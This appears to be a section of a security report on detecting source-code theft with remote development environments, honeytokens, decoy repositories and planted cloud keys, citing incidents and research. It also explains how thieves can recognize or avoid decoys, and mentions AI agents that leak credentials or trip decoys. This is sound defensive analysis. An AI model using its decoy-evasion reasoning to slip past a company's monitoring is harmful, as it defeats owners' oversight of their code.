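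Some work doesn't suit a remote machine. In 2022 Uber's Android developers could build their apps remotely but couldn't run them there on a simulated phone. GitHub made Codespaces voluntary, and some engineers still sometimes worked on their own machines. The companies' adoption rates range from 60% to just over 90%, so a substantial number of people may still keep code on a laptop.

Each exception that allows clones on a laptop weakens the alarm on clones outside the remote machines, because the company has to expect clones on that laptop. Exceptions also tend to outlast the reasons for them. A company that approves three a month and never withdraws any will have 108 after three years. If each one expired after 30 days, only about three would be active at a time. When an exception expires, the company also has to delete the clone from the laptop. It has to do the same for existing clones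 when it first moves engineers to remote machines, or they may keep copies from before the change.

### Evidence that it prevents theft

No company or researcher appears to have published a measurement of how much cloud development environments reduce code theft. The closest evidence is a claim by Coder about Shai-Hulud 2.0, a wave of poisoned npm packages in November 2025. Coder says the organizations that contained the damage fastest were those whose developers didn't work on local laptops. It doesn't name any of them, and it describes recovery times only as "hours" versus "weeks". Even if the claim is correct, it is about how quickly companies cleaned up, and the faster ones may have lost as much code as the others.

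GitHub's experience is a reason not to rely on remote machines alone. The company had made Codespaces the default for work on its main product by August 2021, yet in May 2026 a poisoned extension on one employee's device led to the theft of about 3,800 repositories. GitHub hasn't said whether that employee used Codespaces or whether its repositories accepted clones from any network, so the case can't show how well a stricter arrangement would have worked.

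The case for keeping code off laptops is stronger for thefts like the one xAI alleges, in which Xuechen Li copied files from his company laptop to personal storage. If the laptop had held no code, he would first have had to move the code there from a remote machine, giving xAI another chance to stop or record the transfer. A company could measure the benefit by having trusted staff try to copy out a harmless test repository, half of them from ordinary laptops and half through remote machines. It would then compare how much each group got out before anyone noticed.

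## Decoy repositories and planted credentials

Any detector that monitors normal work will flag some innocent engineers. Honeytokens largely avoid this problem because nobody needs them for work. If curious employees trigger ten honeytoken alerts in a year and a thief triggers one, then one alert in 11 is real, and an analyst can resolve most of the others by asking the employee what happened.

A honeytoken also works however slowly the thief goes, since cloning a single decoy repository is enough to set off an alert.

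### What sets off each kind of decoy

| Decoy | What triggers the alert | What the alert reveals | Does it work after the code has left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud key with no real use | Someone tries the key | Time, network address and which key it was | Yes |
| Repository with no real use | Someone clones it or downloads an archive | Account, credential and time | No |
| Code that needs a library from the company's server | Someone tries to build it | Time and network address | Yes, on a connected machine |
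| Document with a hidden link or script | Someone opens it | Time and network address | Yes, in some programs |

A planted key is a real key to a cloud service such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), but it gives access to nothing of value. The company leaves it in a configuration file or secrets store and watches the cloud provider's records for any attempt to use it, from anywhere in the world.

Somebody tried a working credential from CrowdSec's stolen code a month before the code appeared online. If CrowdSec had planted a monitored key beside that credential, the company might have learned of the theft that day, though the attacker would already have had the code for 87 days.

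A planted key shows where the thief found it but not who the thief is, because everyone who clones a repository gets the same key. The investigator therefore also needs a list of everyone who has cloned that repository, possibly going back months. On GitHub, this requires a stored log stream.

A decoy repository immediately identifies an account that clones it, provided the company collects Git events. Those events won't show someone who only reads the decoy in a browser. If the decoy also contains a planted key, the company may still catch that reader if they try the key.

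Decoy repositories are no use in a Git monorepo, where every clone contains every folder. In a system that logs reads of individual files, such as Perforce with its audit log turned on, one decoy file can do the same job. But an honest engineer who syncs the whole directory tree will trigger an alert too.

### How a planted key caught an attacker at Grafana Labs

Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes an attack that a honeytoken revealed. On 26 April 2025, an outside attacker exploited a misconfigured GitHub workflow to run code in a trusted environment, which exposed the credentials stored there. The attacker then ran TruffleHog, an open-source program that finds credentials and tests whether they work.

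One of the credentials was an AWS key that Grafana Labs had planted. Thinkst, the company that supplied the key, alerted Grafana Labs on Slack when TruffleHog queried AWS to find out who owned it. Grafana Labs says its staff contained the intrusion within minutes.

The company had planted some keys for its whole GitHub organization and others for single repositories, so the alert helped it find how the attacker got in. This was useful because the attacker later deleted their copy of the repository, their pull requests and the workflow run records.

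*Grafana security update*, Grafana Labs' May 2025 review, confirms that planted keys triggered the alert. The company had already reported this in its first notice, two days after the attack. All three accounts come from Grafana Labs, but they agree, and the first appeared while the investigation was still open.

The attacker set off the alert by testing stolen credentials, not by copying code. The attack also exposed a repository of tools, and Grafana Labs mentions no separate alert for that. By August 2025 the company said it had deployed tens of thousands of honeytokens, yet it learned of the much larger theft of May 2026 from a ransom demand. The thieves may not have tried any of the planted keys they copied.

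Other confirmed detections are hard to find. None of the companies that lost code to outsiders in 2026 has publicly said that a honeytoken alerted it, although several haven't said what did.

### How convincing a decoy has to be

*Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, 2009) describes what a good decoy needs. A thief who compares a perfect decoy with a genuine document has a 50% chance of picking the genuine one. The decoy should be attractive and easy to find, and it should differ from other decoys so that a thief who recognizes one can't use it to find the rest. But its legitimate owner should always be able to recognize it.

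That last requirement makes sense for files on one person's laptop, where the owner is honest and the thief is someone else. In a shared repository, the thief may be one of the owners. Telling the team about the decoy would then warn the thief, but honest members may touch it if they aren't told.

To test their decoys on strangers, Bowen and colleagues set up computers with realistic home directories, added files with names such as "stolen passwords", and posted login details on web forums and chat channels. Twenty people logged in during the first week, and five set off an alarm by using login details from the decoys or changing a decoy account's password.

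The 25% is not a reliable detection rate, because an unknown number of the visitors were merely curious. The visitors also didn't know the computers, so they had to look around. Bowen and colleagues wrote that they did not yet have a good way to test the system on employees who use their own access.

They also sent Internet users documents designed to contact a server when opened. This worked in 21 of 25 tests. Three of the four failures involved programs other than Adobe's and Microsoft's, including Google Docs. The software in those tests is now 17 years old, so the success rate could be very different today.

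A decoy file's name can make a large difference to whether people attack it or avoid it. Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues (2024), in *Honeyquest*, showed 47 people examples of file listings, settings and web traffic, and asked what they would attack and what they would avoid as a trap. The table gives results for five of the decoy files.

| File name | Answers that chose to attack it |
|---|---|
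| private-key.pem | 66% |
| backup.tar.gz | 61% |
| keys.json | 52% |
| passwords.txt | 46% |
| SPAM_list.pdf | 17% |

Participants marked the name "passwords.txt" as a trap in 49% of answers. Names containing "backup" or "config" aroused less suspicion than names containing "key" or "password". Decoys also distracted participants, making them about 22% less likely to attack real weaknesses.

The participants knew there might be traps, and in 9% of their answers to harmless examples, they marked a trap that wasn't there. A thief who knows that a company uses decoys may likewise mistake some of its real files for decoys and avoid them.

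AI attackers also fall for decoys, according to *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai that draws on research by Prinos, Brush and Denton. They compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with the answers of 47 people, and concluded that deception works on AI for different reasons than it works on people. This is encouraging for defenders, but the researchers tested the choice of a target, which is much easier to study than a real theft.

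A planted key should also resemble the company's real ones. In *PHANTOM*, Weinberg (2026) generated 32 decoy credentials with details such as a company's own domain and service names, and 32 from generic templates. A program then scored both sets for "human acceptance" without any human participants, partly by looking for the same company details that the generator had added. All of the tailored decoys passed, compared with 6.2% of the generic ones.

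### Decoy source code

In *Software-based Decoy System for Insider Threats* (2012), Park and Stolfo built decoys to catch employees who steal code. Their system turns a real Java program into a fake one by renaming its parts, rearranging it and adding junk code. The fake program still compiles and runs, and the system produces a series of slightly different versions to give the project a believable history.

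The decoy repository includes three kinds of beacons, which are hidden features that contact the company's server. Two are in the project's PDF and web documentation. The third is a library that the program needs but doesn't include, so anyone who tries to build the program has to request it from the company, which reveals the theft.

Park and Stolfo tried the system on 80 open-source projects. After three rounds of changes, the fakes were at most 30% similar to the originals, as measured by a plagiarism detector, and their structure was about as complex. They expected that thieves wouldn't recognize the fakes, but they didn't test this on anyone. They wrote that they had also tested the beacons, but didn't give the results.

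In *HoneyCode* (2021), Nguyen, Liebowitz and colleagues trained neural networks on 3,254 public repositories to generate whole decoy repositories with realistic folders, file names and code. The code doesn't compile, and they accept that anyone with basic programming skills should soon notice. They had in mind hurried intruders who aren't software engineers, so the decoys would work poorly against employees who are programmers.

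*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes RedHerring, a system that rewrites decoy code to match a repository's data types and naming conventions. It is meant to waste the effort of AI agents that look for security flaws and doesn't detect theft, but the same method could presumably make decoys aimed at code thieves more convincing.

### Whether decoys work less well for code

In 2014, Gates and colleagues argued that decoys are harder to use in code repositories because the use of stolen software is harder to detect. They made this point in passing while discussing Bowen and colleagues' decoy documents, and did not test it.

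A planted library address that contacts the company's server when the code is built may not reveal a theft. A thief can read the code, or copy an idea from it, without building anything. A build on a computer with no network connection can't contact the server. A careful engineer will also check where a program gets its libraries before building it, and may notice an address that belongs to the company they stole it from.

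But the company doesn't have to wait for somebody to use the code. Cloning a decoy repository goes through the company's own server, which can log the clone more reliably than a PDF can signal that somebody has opened it. Code repositories also contain credentials, and the cloud provider sees any attempt to use them. The argument therefore applies to decoy programs but much less to decoy repositories and planted keys.

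### The chance that a thief touches a decoy

Suppose a thief can read *N* repositories, of which *d* are decoys, and copies *k* of them at random. The chance of copying at least one decoy is:

```
P = 1 − C(N − d, k) ÷ C(N, k)
```

Here *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If 2 of 10 repositories are decoys and someone copies 3 of the 10, there are 120 possible choices, and 56 of them contain no decoy. The chance of an alert is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

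The next table applies this to the engineer who steals 12 repositories a week for 25 weeks, at a company with 1,000 repositories including the decoys.

| Week | Repositories stolen | 1 decoy | 10 decoys | 50 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1% | 11% | 46% |
| 6 | 72 | 7% | 53% | 98% |
| 12 | 144 | 14% | 79% | Over 99.9% |
| 25 | 300 | 30% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

A CUSUM detector with a threshold of 50 would catch this thief in week 6, when ten decoys would have had about an even chance of doing so. Decoys have a bigger advantage against slower thieves. The engineer who evades CUSUM by taking only three extra repositories a week would have about a 98% chance of copying at least one of the ten decoys over two years.

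These figures are only as good as the assumption that the thief chooses at random, which can fail in several ways:

- A thief who wants the 40 repositories of the training system and knows their names will copy no decoys at all, whether the company has ten or fifty.
- A thief who recognizes half of the ten decoys faces only five. The chance of an alert by week 6 then falls from 53% to 31%.
- A thief who searches for attractive names may be more likely to copy a well-named decoy than the table suggests.
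- A thief who copies everything is certain to copy a decoy, but perhaps not soon enough. With ten decoys in random positions among 1,000 repositories, the first would on average be the 91st repository copied. At the speed of the first wave at Trigger.dev, that would take about four minutes.

A script may copy repositories in alphabetical order, so giving one decoy a name near the start of the alphabet could help. The company can then connect the decoy's alert to an automatic block.

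Decoy repositories work because honest engineers normally clone what their tasks require. If 1,000 engineers each cloned two new repositories a week at random instead, ten decoys would cause about 20 false alarms a week.

A similar calculation applies to planted keys. A thief who finds 16 real keys and 4 planted ones and tries one at random has a 20% chance of choosing a planted key. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which studies AI agents that leak credentials, uses this reasoning and warns that the protection can collapse when an attacker can tell which key is real. An engineer can often tell by checking which key the company's software uses. An outsider who tests every key with a program like TruffleHog will also test the planted ones, unless the program recognizes them. According to Grafana Labs, TruffleHog can identify some free honeytokens without contacting AWS, which is one reason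 to use a less recognizable kind.

### Curious colleagues, scanners and AI agents

Honeytokens cause some false alarms. Before Grafana Labs announced its honeytokens to staff, a few employees set some off while looking around. The security team asked them why they had used the credentials, then closed the alerts.

A company can reduce such alarms by telling staff about the decoys, but this also warns any thief among them. Grafana Labs advises publishing the decoys' common names and locations on an internal wiki, which suits a company that worries mainly about outsiders. It considers a silent rollout better for catching insiders, though with more false alarms. A compromise is to announce that decoys exist without listing where they are.

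Automated scanners set off alarms more regularly. Strangers constantly search public repositories for keys, so Grafana Labs recommends planting few honeytokens there. After the attack, it also made the TruffleHog scanner a compulsory step in its own build system. A company that does this has to stop the scanner from testing its planted keys, and few people should be able to read the list of exceptions because it reveals the decoys.

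Backup systems, code search and mirrors may copy every repository, including the decoys, so their accounts may need to be exempt from decoy alerts. Since a thief could steal an exempt account's credentials, it would be safer to exempt each account only when it is used from its usual machine.

AI agents are harder to exempt because they often work under an engineer's name. An agent searching dozens of repositories for a useful example could clone a decoy, or try a planted key because the task seems to need it. If the company keeps session records, they should show whether the engineer asked for this. An alert from an agent is still worth investigating, since an engineer could use the agent to steal code.

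The alert also has to reach somebody who understands it. Grafana Labs recommends using a separate key for each location, recording where each key is and who owns it, and testing that the alert arrives. It advises giving keys ordinary names such as AWS_API_CREDS, because a name like CANARY_TOKEN_AWS reveals the trap. After a key sets off an alert, the company should keep the key as evidence and plant a new one.

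### Employees who know the code

An engineer who steals their own team's code has no reason to touch a decoy, because they know what each of the team's repositories is for, and one that nobody on the team has mentioned would look odd. Decoys are much more likely to catch an employee who explores other teams' work, a behavior Facade is also designed to detect.

A planted key in one of the eleven repositories has a slightly better chance of setting off an alert. The engineer probably won't try the key himself, because he wants the code and can see that the software runs without it. But his new employer could set off the alert without knowing the code is stolen, if it scans all incoming code with a program that tests credentials.
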